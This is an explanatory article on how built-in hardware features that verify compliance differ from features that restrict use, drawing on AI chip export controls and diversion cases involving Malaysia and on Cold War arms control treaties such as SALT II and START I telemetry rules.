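# Built-in hardware features that verify compliance, compared with features that restrict use

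## Restricting a technology and checking how it is used

A built-in restriction is a feature of a piece of equipment that blocks or limits some use of it, to stop the holder from breaking a rule. Examples include a coded lock on a weapon and a speed limiter on a lorry. A verification feature produces evidence that lets an outsider check whether the holder has broken a rule, without blocking any use. Governments have relied on both in fields as different as nuclear arms control and road haulage, and in the 2020s legislators and researchers began to debate both for the processors that train and run AI models. The two are easy to confuse because one device can do both.

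### AI chips and export controls

AI chips are processors specialised for training and running AI models, and operators usually install them by the thousand in data centres. Customers can rent the chips' computing power remotely without receiving any hardware, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. States control the chips because of what that computing power can produce. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that runs American export controls, lists better weapons of mass destruction and cyber-espionage among the dangers. States control the chips mainly through export licences, which are government permissions to send a controlled item to a particular recipient, often with conditions on where the item may go next. Diversion means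 moving controlled equipment to a place or user that its export licence does not allow. Because the United States restricts sales of its most advanced chips to China, a third country that can buy them more easily becomes an attractive route for diversion.

CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) describes Malaysia as a regional data-centre hub that has drawn nearly US$100 billion of investment since 2021. The Bureau places it, with Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, among countries with a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips bound for any of these five countries have needed an American licence since 19 November 2026, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States.

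### Four responses to one sale

Suppose that a Malaysian company orders 4,000 AI chips from an American maker for a data centre outside Kuala Lumpur. The US government does not mind the chips being used there but does not want them to reach China, so its condition is that they stay in the building. The Malaysian company is the owner, the party that holds and operates the equipment and whose compliance is in question. The US government is the verifier, the outside party that checks the owner's compliance.

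The US government can refuse the sale. Restriction covers any rule or device that prevents or forbids the possession, transfer or use of a technology, and refusal is its plainest form. It keeps these 4,000 chips out of that building, but it turns away a buyer who may have been honest. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argued that export controls must be very broad to work alone, and that such broad controls harm American chip firms and risk alienating partner countries. Refusing one buyer also does not settle where other chips end up. The Straits Times' *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer* cites a 2024 Reuters investigation, which found that Chinese entities had obtained restricted Nvidia chips through local resellers after Washington tightened its rules. Reuters could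 not establish whether the resellers had acquired their stock before the change.

Alternatively, the government can license the sale on the condition that the chips stay in the data centre, and require the owner to sign an agreement to keep them there. This is also a restriction, because it forbids a transfer, but it depends on the owner's conduct once the owner has the chips.

A real case from November 2026 closely resembles the invented one. Bloomberg reported that a server system built by the Taiwanese company Gigabyte, containing 72 of Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips, was in a Shanghai data centre. Gigabyte matched the serial numbers to a shipment it had made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. The company said it had obtained all the required export permits and had signed agreements barring resale to restricted destinations, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found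 In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). It also said it did not know how the equipment had reached China.

Gigabyte has not said that its customer broke the agreement, only that it would halt shipments if it found a breach. Bloomberg uncovered the move by identifying the chips from serial numbers in Chinese documents. The permits and assurances did not change when the rack left Malaysia, so they could not reveal that it had gone. The Korea Times' *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* (2026) reports that since July 2025 anyone exporting high-performance American AI chips from Malaysia has needed a permit, and that giving customs false information about them is a serious offence. That rule was already in force when the rack arrived, but a rule's existence is not evidence that owners follow it. A year later the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament,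 "We do not even know who is importing these chips", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

A third option is to build a lock into the chip. CNAS describes one design, the "operating license", in which a security module lets the chip work only with a current licence key, which the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. If each of the 4,000 chips needed a new key every month, Washington could stop the chips anywhere by withholding the keys. This would not require the owner's goodwill, but whoever issues the keys would have to know when to withhold them. A company that had secretly shipped its chips to Shanghai could keep requesting keys from its Malaysian office, and a simple lock of this kind would keep accepting them. CNAS suggests operating licences for cases where a separate inquiry has already found that an owner acquired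 chips in breach of an export agreement, or where a user refuses a legally required check. A designer could make the key depend on the chip's location, but the chip would then also need a way to establish its location.

The remaining option is a feature that lets the US government see where the chips are. It might rely on location verification, which usually estimates a chip's distance from a trusted server by how quickly the chip responds. Because the feature blocks nothing, a chip moved from Malaysia to Shanghai would run just as well, but the government could learn of the move from the chip's response times or its failure to respond, without relying on journalists to trace it. The Chip Security Act would take this approach. The bill was close to passage in December 2026, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

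### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Monitoring is the collection of data used for verification, without yet judging compliance. Verification is gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping a rule. Data from a location check, for example, must still be assessed before they support a finding about the owner. Writers on arms control draw the line between monitoring and verification in slightly different places. Ifft (2014), in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, notes that "verification" generally refers to a judgement at the political level. Krass (1985), in *Verification*, describes a longer process that begins with monitoring, continues with processing and analysing the data, and ends with decisions about whether an event was a violation and how much it matters.

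In the Malaysian case, suppose that one week 3,960 chips answer from the right place and 40 do not answer at all. Monitoring ends there, and an analyst compares the 40 serial numbers with repair records, power cuts and the pattern of earlier weeks. The chips may be on their way to China, or they may be faulty and in storage. Krass defines a false alarm as an innocent event that sets off the process as a violation would, and points out that a verifier can suppress false alarms at any stage only by making that stage less sensitive to real violations. If the Bureau ignores every gap smaller than 50 chips, it avoids many pointless inquiries, but an owner who learns the threshold can sell 49. The Bureau could instead follow up every gap and sort the cases later, which takes more time and more skilled people. Somebody must also decide whether losing 40 of 4,000 chips would be serious even if the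 worst explanation were true. Krass describes this last step as largely political and harder to agree on than the content of the evidence.

Enforcement is whatever a government or other party does to stop, reverse or punish a violation. Krass treats this response as separate from verification, and Ifft judges it probably the weakest aspect of verification regimes, citing North Korea, Iraq and Iran. The US government could respond to the Malaysian company's violation by cancelling the licence, stopping further shipments, prosecuting anyone within its reach or blacklisting the company. In November 2026 it blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud-computing company, over the risk of diversion. Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing. Blacklisting a company does not bring chips back from Shanghai, but a working lock could at least stop them from running there, and CNAS accordingly describes operating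 licences as an enforcement mechanism. The same lock can therefore restrict use from the day of sale and help enforce the rules once somebody has detected a breach.

### Regulators and rival states

How a verifier gets evidence depends on its legal relationship to the owner. A regulator that checks a firm under its own country's law can have powers to demand records, enter premises and punish false statements without the firm's agreement. Malaysia's trade ministry has roughly this relationship to the data-centre company, although its powers have gaps that ordinary legislation could close. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports a proposal to require anyone planning a data centre to disclose its operator, its location and its number of graphics processing units, the most common type of AI chip. At the same event, Johari said that there were no plans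 to investigate Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, and questioned what law would apply if it had bought chips for its own use. The ministry announced an investigation the next day.

Rival states have no common legislature or police force. Each controls access to its own territory, so inspectors can enter only on terms that the inspected state has already accepted. For this reason Krass calls verification an inherently co-operative process, even though each side analyses the evidence for itself and decides on its own response. States remain suspicious even when they co-operate, because it is almost impossible to design a monitoring device that detects only what the treaty covers. A device in a missile factory, or in a data centre that does military work, could also gather secrets. Disputes are also harder to settle between states. A court can decide whether a firm broke the law,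 but Ifft treats the question of who decides that a state's activity is illegal as largely political. A treaty can gain some of the strength of ordinary regulation if states write its obligations into domestic law, with penalties. Ifft urges them to do this, partly so that scientists and engineers know when their work is illegal and may report it.

The Malaysian sale falls between these situations, because the United States is neither Malaysia's rival nor its government. The United States claims that its export rules still apply to chips after they leave the country, and it can refuse the next shipment. Its rule of November 2026 also lists import restrictions and tighter licensing among the possible consequences for countries that tolerate evasion. But it still depends on Malaysian help for customs records and for much of its knowledge of what happens inside the building, and even friendly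 governments sometimes give each other little help of this kind. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* reports a complaint by Singaporean authorities that they received "limited information or assistance" from their American counterparts during a 2025 inquiry into Megaspeed and other companies.

### Why governments look to the equipment itself

The Bureau has few inspectors. It made 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, or about 25 per country, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*, and chips are only one of the goods it controls. Officers stationed at American embassies and consulates carried out about 88% of the checks. Malaysia alone has 117 approved data-centre projects, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged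 re-exports* (2026). Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era* reports that in July 2026 the Commerce Department's under secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, told a congressional committee that investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle. The administration has asked Congress to raise the Bureau's enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, which Mondaq reports would add 40 export control officers abroad. Most sites would still have no inspector on most days.

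Visits can also mislead. An American indictment unsealed in March 2026 alleges that three men used a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion of servers, many of which went on to China in unmarked boxes. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the defendants set out thousands of non-working replicas for the manufacturer's auditors to inspect. Before a later visit by the Commerce Department, two participants allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers and move them onto replicas. If the allegations are true, an inspector could have counted the right number of servers and matched their serial numbers while the real ones were in another country. A replica would fail a check that requires an answer only the working chip can compute.

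Even an honest count of equipment is reliable only for the day of the visit, because equipment can be moved. *Gigabyte Says Malaysian Customer Received NVIDIA Servers Found In China* notes that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had argued that the company's GB300 NVL72 rack would be difficult to smuggle because of its size and weight. But Bloomberg traced a Gigabyte rack of that type to Shanghai.

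A rule about how chips are used can be broken without moving them. The American rule of November 2026 requires a licence when a data centre gives companies with headquarters in China, among other places, access to more than a set amount of computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that chips already installed abroad can become subject to the requirement if their use changes. The building would look much the same from the road or from a satellite, whoever the customer was. Malaysia does not require data centres to name their end users, although people in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market, according to The Straits Times.

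A feature inside the chip is present at every site every day, which is its main attraction for a verifier with few staff, but this also gives the chip's owner constant access to it. CNAS warned that commercial versions of the necessary security technology are not typically designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. As a feasible next step, it proposed chips on which any attempt at tampering leaves a permanent mark, for use where inspectors can still visit occasionally to check.

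## Four tests that separate a restriction from a means of verification

The location check, the monthly licence key and the permanent tamper mark described above could all sit inside the same chip, so the fact that a feature is built in does not settle what kind of feature it is. Four questions do:

1. What happens when somebody breaks the rule: does the machine stop, or does evidence appear?
2. Who receives the evidence?
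3. Who can change the feature or switch it off?
4. Whose word must the verifier take?

People who protect cargo have long distinguished between stopping a breach and recording one. The magazine American Scientist (2006) contrasts locks, which resist a break-in, with tamper-indicating seals, which only leave evidence of one. Seals suit cases where stopping an intruder is impractical and finding out afterwards is good enough. Barrier seals combine a lock and a seal, and shippers often use them on lorries, railcars and containers.

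### One vault, three devices

Suppose a state keeps 60 missiles in an underground vault and has agreed with a rival to open the door no more than four times a year, for maintenance. The state is the owner and the rival is the verifier.

The owner first fits a time lock that lets the vault door open on only four dates a year. No evidence leaves the building, and the owner's locksmith can reset the dates in an afternoon. So the rival has to take the owner's word that the lock exists, that it allows only four dates and that the vault has no other door. The lock may still be worth having because it stops a disobedient officer, which is also a purpose of coded locks on nuclear weapons.

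An ordinary door with a counter could replace the time lock. The counter advances by one at each opening and sits in a case closed with the rival's seal, and the rival's inspectors read it every January. The door still opens a fifth time, and the missiles could be in the field by evening. The rival learns of this in January, when the counter shows five. The owner could smash the counter, but the broken seal would itself be evidence. The rival no longer has to trust the owner's count of openings, but it still depends on the seal being hard to copy and the counter covering every entrance.

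A yearly reading may come too late, so the rival might ask for a counter that transmits its total every week. Transmitting the data creates new ways to cheat. *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* describes work on this problem at Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory. It assumes that a host and a monitor each expect the other to deceive, and examines how either could forge, alter or retransmit the data. In the vault example, the owner could record a genuine message showing three openings and send it again after the fifth. The rival could change a four to a five and accuse the owner in front of its allies. Both sides, and any third party they want to convince, therefore need messages that neither side can fake.

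In the last version, the owner puts back the time lock but seals its dial behind glass. Inspectors can read the dates, test the bolts and see on later visits whether anyone has opened the case. The lock keeps the door shut on other days, as the original did, but the rival now has evidence that it is there and works. This is a checkable restriction, meaning a built-in restriction that an outsider can confirm is present and working.

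| | Outsiders cannot check it | Outsiders can check it |
|---|---|---|
| **Blocks use** | Built-in restriction alone: a time lock that only the owner can examine | Checkable restriction: a time lock with its dial behind sealed glass |
| **Does not block use** | Private record: a logbook that the owner's guards keep for themselves | Verification feature: a sealed counter |

The table leaves out who controls the feature. If the rival held the only key to the readable lock, the lock would stay in the same cell of the table, but the rival could keep the owner's missiles underground during a war. A state that buys chips with an operating licence has a similar worry about whoever issues the keys.

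Applying the tests to a particular design is safer than relying on its label. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) sorts 20 hardware mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement. Counting a chip's operations is classed as monitoring, but some of the designs listed there halt the chip when the count reaches a limit, which makes them restrictions too. Nvidia's H100 chips already contain performance counters, but these exist for debugging, and Ansari judges them weak against an owner who wants to cheat, because firmware can access them.

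### The case for verification features

The argument for building verification features into equipment is that rivals will not accept limits they cannot check, and inspection by people is costly and intrusive. Equipment that produces its own evidence would reduce both the cost and the intrusion, making possible some agreements that states would otherwise refuse.

Cold War diplomacy gives the opening premise a good deal of support. Finkelstein (1962), in *Arms inspection*, summed up the West's slogan as no more disarmament than control, and the Soviet bloc's as no more control than disarmament. Krass, writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), explained that the two sides were deadlocked because Americans regarded promises without adequate control as empty, while the Soviet government regarded verification without disarmament as close to espionage. States also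 held back from the Chemical Weapons Convention for decades until negotiators had worked out how to verify it, according to Harack, Trager and colleagues in *Verification for International AI Governance*.

The Biological Weapons Convention is a counterexample, because it has no verification protocol. Harack and colleagues attribute this partly to the great powers' belief that secret violations were unlikely to seriously threaten their security. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and notes that some rely on tools as weak as self-reporting. In Vaynman's account, states that broadly expect each other to comply can manage with limited exchanges of information, while states that expect cheating will risk an agreement only with intensive monitoring. So the premise holds mainly where a secret breach could shift the balance between rivals. Even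 then, rivals can settle for less than certainty. The US secretary of state George Shultz defended the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1988 while conceding that verification is never 100 per cent.

The claim that inspection is costly is weaker than the claim that it is intrusive. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, treat inspection budgets as typically negligible compared with the cost of arming or fighting. Vaynman's later book gives material costs more weight, but it counts equipment installed for continuous detection as expensive, like frequent inspections and extra satellites. Developing instruments can also be expensive. Finkelstein reported that Project Vela, the US Defense Department's research on detecting nuclear tests, had a budget of $60 million in one year. Money matters more to an export-control agency short of inspectors than to two superpowers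 negotiating over missiles.

The evidence for intrusiveness is better. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of missile facilities anytime, anywhere, and American officials then concluded that they could not accept such inspections at home. Finkelstein observed that the Soviet Union relied on secrecy both as a military asset and as part of how it governed, so inspectors threatened more than its weapons. He doubted that even an open society would easily accept inspection that might expose industrial and commercial secrets.

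### Transparency and security

Whether equipment can reduce this intrusion depends on what makes monitoring dangerous to the state that accepts it. Coe and Vaynman argue that monitoring good enough to reveal cheating may also reveal military weaknesses. They use this to explain why states engage in expensive arms races when they could in principle negotiate the same outcome without paying for the weapons. Fear of secret cheating cannot be the whole explanation, because a state could remove that fear by opening its territory to the other side.

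They express this in a model in which one state may arm and another may monitor it. Let τ be the probability that monitoring detects an attempt to arm in a given period. Below some minimum value of τ, cheating is worth trying, so the monitoring state will not agree. Above some maximum value, the monitoring state learns so much that it would gain more by attacking or arming against its exposed rival than by keeping the agreement. The rival foresees this and refuses. If a state's own spies and satellites cannot provide the minimum, an agreement is possible only when

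minimum τ for transparency ≤ maximum τ for security.

Suppose, for illustration, that the rival in the vault example needs a 60 per cent chance of detecting a breach. If its inspectors had to roam the whole base to achieve that, they would also see the air defences and the guards' routines, so the owner might accept no more than a 40 per cent chance. No level of inspection would satisfy both sides. If a counter revealed only the number of times the vault was opened, the owner might accept up to 80 per cent, and any level between 60 and 80 per cent would satisfy both.

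Iraq shows how severe the conflict between transparency and security can become. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The security office responsible for hiding the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and he lived in the palaces large enough to hide weapons work. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was supporting efforts to overthrow Saddam. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq was protecting its regime, and that without this conflict it could have accepted full inspection and the 2003 war would not have happened.

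The INF negotiations had a better outcome because the negotiators narrowed what inspectors could learn. During the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the United States dropped its demand that inspectors be allowed to go anywhere and proposed intrusive inspection of a single production site. A sensor there would show whether a departing missile was a banned type, without revealing technical details of the permitted missiles made there. American officials accepted that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations.

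This favours built-in evidence that is as narrow as possible. Harack and colleagues suggest that a mechanism able to show only compliance might face no trade-off, although past mechanisms often exposed extra information. But sometimes the fact the verifier needs is the one being kept secret. Between the world wars, the British Admiralty opposed inspection partly because some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was tolerable only while other countries did not know. Even a device that only counted those stocks would have revealed the shortage. A device that showed only whether the stocks exceeded an agreed limit would have been safer, and information barriers apply the same idea to nuclear warheads. Chips pose a similar difficulty, because a military may want to keep their location secret.

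The owner may suspect that even a narrow device gathers other secrets. Coe and Vaynman suggest a neutral third party that would inspect freely and report only whether a state was complying, but they warn that the parties may suspect it of bias or infiltration. A sealed instrument that reports only compliance invites the same suspicions. Krass adds that treaties protecting each side's monitoring from interference still let states block the gathering of unrelated military intelligence. An owner who suspected that the vault counter contained a microphone would have a reason to remove it.

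A built-in feature, however well it works, gives evidence only about the equipment that contains it. The counter on the vault door cannot show that there is no second vault. Harack and colleagues describe this as an asymmetry, because a state can easily show that something exists, but showing that nothing else exists may take a great deal of evidence. The problem is smaller when the total is known. If inspectors know that the factory made 60 missiles and can account for all 60, they can rule out a second vault holding more of them.

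For AI chips, the premise that equipment can supply the evidence still depends partly on future development. Ansari finds that the mechanisms treaties most need, including reliable on-chip metering, are the least mature. The paper cites one estimate that such features would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to deploy widely enough.

### From better evidence to an agreement

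Two Cold War comparisons fit the conclusion that verification features make new agreements possible. Talks on freezing strategic weapons failed in 1964, but similar talks, SALT I, succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which had made it possible to count missiles from outside. The INF talks failed in their first round, when the proposed inspections would have exposed too much, and succeeded after the two sides agreed on narrower inspections.

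Other things also changed between the rounds. Soviet leaders came to believe that their military resisted inspection more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect Soviet power. Vaynman puts more emphasis on domestic politics. In late 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers were studying Ronald Reagan's falling popularity and the Iran–Contra scandal, while American officials were debating whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Vaynman argues that such uncertainty makes rivals more willing to gamble on an agreement, provided it includes intensive monitoring. If so, better instruments would matter most when political changes had already created an opportunity for an agreement.

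Governments can also use verification as a pretext. According to the preface to Krass's book, disagreements about verification often conceal disagreements about whether arms control is desirable at all. Finkelstein suggested that a government might prefer to argue about inspection in the abstract because bargaining over which weapons to limit might reveal its strategic worries. The issue of verification can also serve to manipulate public opinion on arms control, as *Politics of verification* points out. A better counter would remove such a government's excuse but would not give it a reason to sign.

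Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* treats openness to a deal as a precondition for any serious discussion of enforcement. States need not be friendly to be open to a deal. War on the Rocks notes that they have reached arms control agreements in tense periods too. The argument for verification features therefore applies when rivals want a limit but cannot find a safe way to monitor it, and is weak when one of them does not want the limit.

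### Whether evidence matters without punishment

Suppose the counter shows five in January and the rival does nothing. The owner then has little reason to stop at five. Critics can therefore argue that verification is just an indirect form of restriction, because it limits the owner only through fear of punishment.

The American strategist Fred Iklé, who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, gave the classic version of this argument in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960). He held that the risk of detection will not deter a violator who does not expect the consequences to outweigh the gains. According to Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, Iklé added in 1961 that if the injured state merely restores the military position that would have existed without the treaty, the violator may be no worse off for having cheated.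 Iklé therefore wanted potential victims to show that they would go further, by accepting higher defence spending and the risk of more intense military competition, but he doubted that they would.

Later experience gives the objection some force. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. States have even less reason to act on a violation that does not threaten them. Roberts notes that Middle Eastern members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in restoring North Korea's compliance, as did East Asian states in the Iraqi problem. But he also counts more than 30 arms control measures that the United States joined in the four decades after Iklé wrote, so cheating evidently did not persuade presidents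 and senators to give up on such agreements.

The objection is right that deterrence requires a higher chance of detection when the likely penalty is smaller. But Krass gives verification a second purpose, building confidence by demonstrating compliance. When the counter shows four, the rival can leave its own missiles in storage, and no punishment is needed. Iraq had largely stopped its weapons work but could not safely prove it, and a lock that outsiders could not check would not have helped.

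A response to a violation need not be punishment. A rival that learns of a fifth opening can disperse its forces or build more missiles without anyone else's consent, or it can decide that no response is necessary. A time lock would keep guards from opening the vault a fifth time to put out a fire. Without the lock, they can put out the fire, and the owner can show the inspectors the burnt wiring afterward.

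Evidence from built-in hardware features might make joint action against violators easier. Iklé thought the public had to see evidence of a violation as authoritative and impartial. According to Roberts, the Reagan administration damaged American credibility when it failed to persuade many allies of its "Yellow Rain" allegations that the Soviet Union and its proxies had used chemical and biological weapons. Governments would have less reason to doubt a reading that each could authenticate for itself. They could still be tempted to stall, however. Roberts suspects that some states find it more convenient to dispute American evidence than to join in punishing the violator.

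### Whether a good enough lock is sufficient

If nobody can force the time lock, an owner who wants to restrain its own officers has largely no need for a counter. Nobody can open the vault a fifth time, so there is no violation to record, and the owner can examine the lock whenever it likes. The rival does not have that access, and it needs to know that the lock is as strong as the owner claims, that every door has one, and that the owner has not removed it since the last visit. A stronger lock resolves none of these doubts unless the rival can inspect it, which would make it a checkable restriction.

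A government whose own industry makes the locked equipment is in a better position, because it can find out what left the factory. After delivery, though, the buyer can tamper with it. Like CNAS, Ansari favours hardware that reveals tampering, and compares this standard to the one nuclear inspectors use. If a buyer could defeat a lock without leaving a trace, the exporting government might be worse off than with no lock, because it would have stopped looking for violations.

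A lock must also separate permitted uses from forbidden ones at the moment of use, and the two often look alike. In the 1920s and 1930s, a factory making commercial vehicles could quickly switch to military production, so limits on land and air forces were hard to verify without intrusive inspection. Coe and Vaynman point out that the great powers could have banned all mechanised vehicles, civilian and military. Spies could probably have checked such a ban without inspectors, but every country that joined would have had to give up its civilian lorries.

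## Missiles and bombers designed to be counted

American and Soviet negotiators met a similar problem in the 1970s, because one type of aircraft could serve as either a bomber or a tanker. Neither government wanted to scrap its tankers to make its bombers easier for the other to count. Their treaties of that decade did not provide for inspections on either side's territory, so any evidence had to be visible to national technical means, the satellites, radars and other sensors that a state uses to observe another from outside. The negotiators required the owner to alter the aircraft.

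### Bombers and tankers in SALT II

Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II, the second agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in June 1979. It limited each side to a combined 2,400 long-range missile launchers, heavy bombers and similar weapons, with the limit falling to 2,250 in 1981. The US Senate never voted on the treaty, so it never entered into force, although both governments said for some years that they would not undercut it.

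The *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1979) lists the Soviet Myasishchev, which Americans called the Bison, as a heavy bomber. The Soviet Union also used 31 of these aircraft as tankers, to refuel other aircraft in flight. Every aircraft of a heavy-bomber type counted towards the ceiling unless it had "functionally related observable differences" showing that it could not do a heavy bomber's job. The Soviet Union agreed to give its 31 tankers such differences within six months of the treaty taking effect.

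"Observable" meant that the other side could verify the difference by national technical means, and "functionally related" meant that the difference had to affect what the aircraft could do. If the Soviet air force had only painted a white band round each tanker, an American analyst could have counted 31 banded aircraft in a satellite photograph. But a ground crew could still have loaded bombs into a banded aircraft, so the band would have shown only how the owner wished to classify it. Removing the bomb bay and building in refuelling equipment large enough to show in a photograph would have given the analyst evidence about the aircraft itself. To use it as a bomber again, the owner would have had to undo visible work, and SALT II would have counted it as a bomber as soon as it left the workshop.

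An alteration of this kind is a checkable restriction because the change visible in the photograph also keeps the aircraft from bombing. Under SALT II, a B-52 without long-range cruise missiles needed only "externally observable differences" from a B-52 that carried them. These differences did not have to affect what the aircraft could do, and one that did not was purely a verification feature. Less was at stake in this case because both kinds of B-52 already counted as heavy bombers, and the difference determined only whether an aircraft also counted towards a second, lower limit.

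The two sides negotiated exemptions from the rule for some aircraft whose classification was in doubt. They agreed to treat the Tupolev-142, an anti-submarine relative of the Tupolev-95 bomber, as a different type that needed no visible alteration, and they dealt with the disputed Backfire bomber separately.

Missiles were harder to classify by sight because the nose cone hid the warheads. SALT II therefore counted them by type. Once a side had flight-tested a missile with two or more separately aimed warheads, every missile of that type counted as a multiple-warhead missile, even if some carried only one. The same presumption applied to launchers. The treaty also named two Soviet areas, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, where every launcher of intercontinental missiles would count as a multiple-warhead launcher. These rules overstated some forces, but they meant the two sides did not have to argue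 about what was inside each silo. They also made flight tests an important source of evidence, since a test could reveal how many warheads a missile could release.

### What a missile transmits in a test

Engineers can rarely recover a test missile in one piece to find out why, for example, a stage stopped burning early. They fit it with sensors and have it radio the measurements to the ground during the flight, in transmissions called telemetry. A US government commentary, *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information*, explains that the equipment groups binary digits into words and words into frames, and marks each frame with a distinctive pattern so that a receiver can find its place. One position in the frame might hold the acceleration and another a temperature.

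A foreign ship or ground station within range can record the same signal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, analysts can learn from it the missile's launch weight, how long its fuel burned, and how often it manoeuvred to release re-entry vehicles, the shells that carry warheads back through the atmosphere. They can also estimate its throw-weight, which is the combined weight of the re-entry vehicles, the mechanism that aims and releases them, and any decoys.

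The step from acceleration to weight uses Newton's second law. An engine with thrust *T* gives a vehicle of mass *m* an acceleration *a* = *T*/*m*. Suppose that the releasing mechanism and its load accelerate at 2.0 metres per second squared, and that the figure rises to 2.5 immediately after a release, with the thrust unchanged. Then

mass after ÷ mass before = 2.0 ÷ 2.5 = 0.8,

so the released object made up a fifth of the mass. An analyst who also knew that the thrust was 4,000 newtons could work out that the mass had fallen from 2,000 to 1,600 kilograms and that the object weighed 400. Several such jumps would point to several objects. A real calculation must also allow for the fuel burned in the meantime.

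The owner can prevent all this by encrypting the signal. Its own engineers have the key and still get all the data, while the foreign station records a signal it cannot read. The owner can also send the signal in a narrow beam towards its own receivers, or store the data in a capsule that is recovered after the flight.

### From a partial ban to an exchange of tapes

Verifying SALT II required telemetry because the treaty limited the characteristics of new missiles as well as their number. But it let both sides encrypt their data except where this "impedes verification of compliance". As the Congressional Research Service points out, the treaty did not specify which data were necessary for verification, so the side conducting the test decided. The Reagan administration later accused the Soviet Union of encrypting data needed for verification. A list of the necessary measurements would have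 settled many such disputes, but it would also have shown each side which signals the other could intercept and relied on.

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START I, largely removed the owner's discretion in 1991. Its text, in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *START I Treaty*, required a side testing a long-range missile to broadcast all measurements made on board. With limited exceptions, the side could not encrypt or jam the broadcast, send it in a narrow beam, or store the data in capsules. After the flight, it also had to hand over tapes of the broadcast so that the verifier did not have to rely on what its own receivers had picked up.

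The treaty's *Protocol on Telemetric Information* required the missile's owner to describe the format of the frames and the method of encoding, so that the other side could interpret the tapes. The owner also had to supply a record of the missile's acceleration, precise to better than a tenth of a metre per second squared, with at least five readings a second. Such a record would clearly show the release in the example above, where the acceleration changed by half a metre per second squared. The material was originally due within 50 days of the flight, but the parties later extended the deadline to 65 days.

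Owners had to name only the measurements needed to work out acceleration, the separation of stages and the release of re-entry vehicles. They could give any other item in the frame a bare label, so the verifier would know where the number was and how to decode it, but not what it measured. Owners could also choose what to measure, but an owner that made no relevant measurements still had to supply the acceleration record, if necessary from its engineers' estimates.

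The exceptions made the same distinction between the missile's lifting power and the secrets of its warheads. Each side could encrypt or encapsulate some data in up to eleven tests a year, but it could never encrypt data about the stages or the releasing mechanism, which revealed throw-weight and the number of releases. Capsules were mainly for the part of re-entry when hot, electrically charged gas surrounds the re-entry vehicle and blocks radio signals.

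Data from a capsule could have been forged, because the verifier had received no signal while the capsule was recording. The protocol therefore had the re-entry vehicle broadcast its measurements before and after the radio blackout where possible, along with some of those recorded during it. The verifier could compare its own recording of these broadcasts with the overlapping parts of the tape. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information*, the broadcasts helped the verifier confirm that the tape was authentic.

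Telemetry mattered to START I because the treaty limited throw-weight and assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile, partly on the evidence of flight tests. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, set no limit on throw-weight and counted the warheads actually on each missile. The US defense secretary, Robert Gates, said the United States no longer needed Russian telemetry to verify compliance.

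The treaty still included some exchange of telemetry as a confidence-building measure. The Congressional Research Service reports that Russia resisted this during the negotiations, arguing that a full exchange would be unequal because Russia was developing new missiles while the United States only occasionally tested old ones. The two sides compromised by exchanging data on an equal number of launches, up to five a year each. Under the treaty's *Annex on Telemetric Information*, a country could not encrypt data on launches it put forward for exchange, but it could use any method to deny access to data from its other launches. The exchange excluded data from re-entry vehicles.

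The Daily Signal, a conservative American news outlet, objected when the parties settled on only one exchange a year. It predicted that Moscow would offer tests of ageing missiles and encrypt those of new ones. The annex let each party choose which of its launches to share, so the objection was reasonable as a concern about learning less about new Russian missiles. It was weaker as a concern about compliance, because New START had other ways of counting what it limited.

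### Serial numbers for missiles that move

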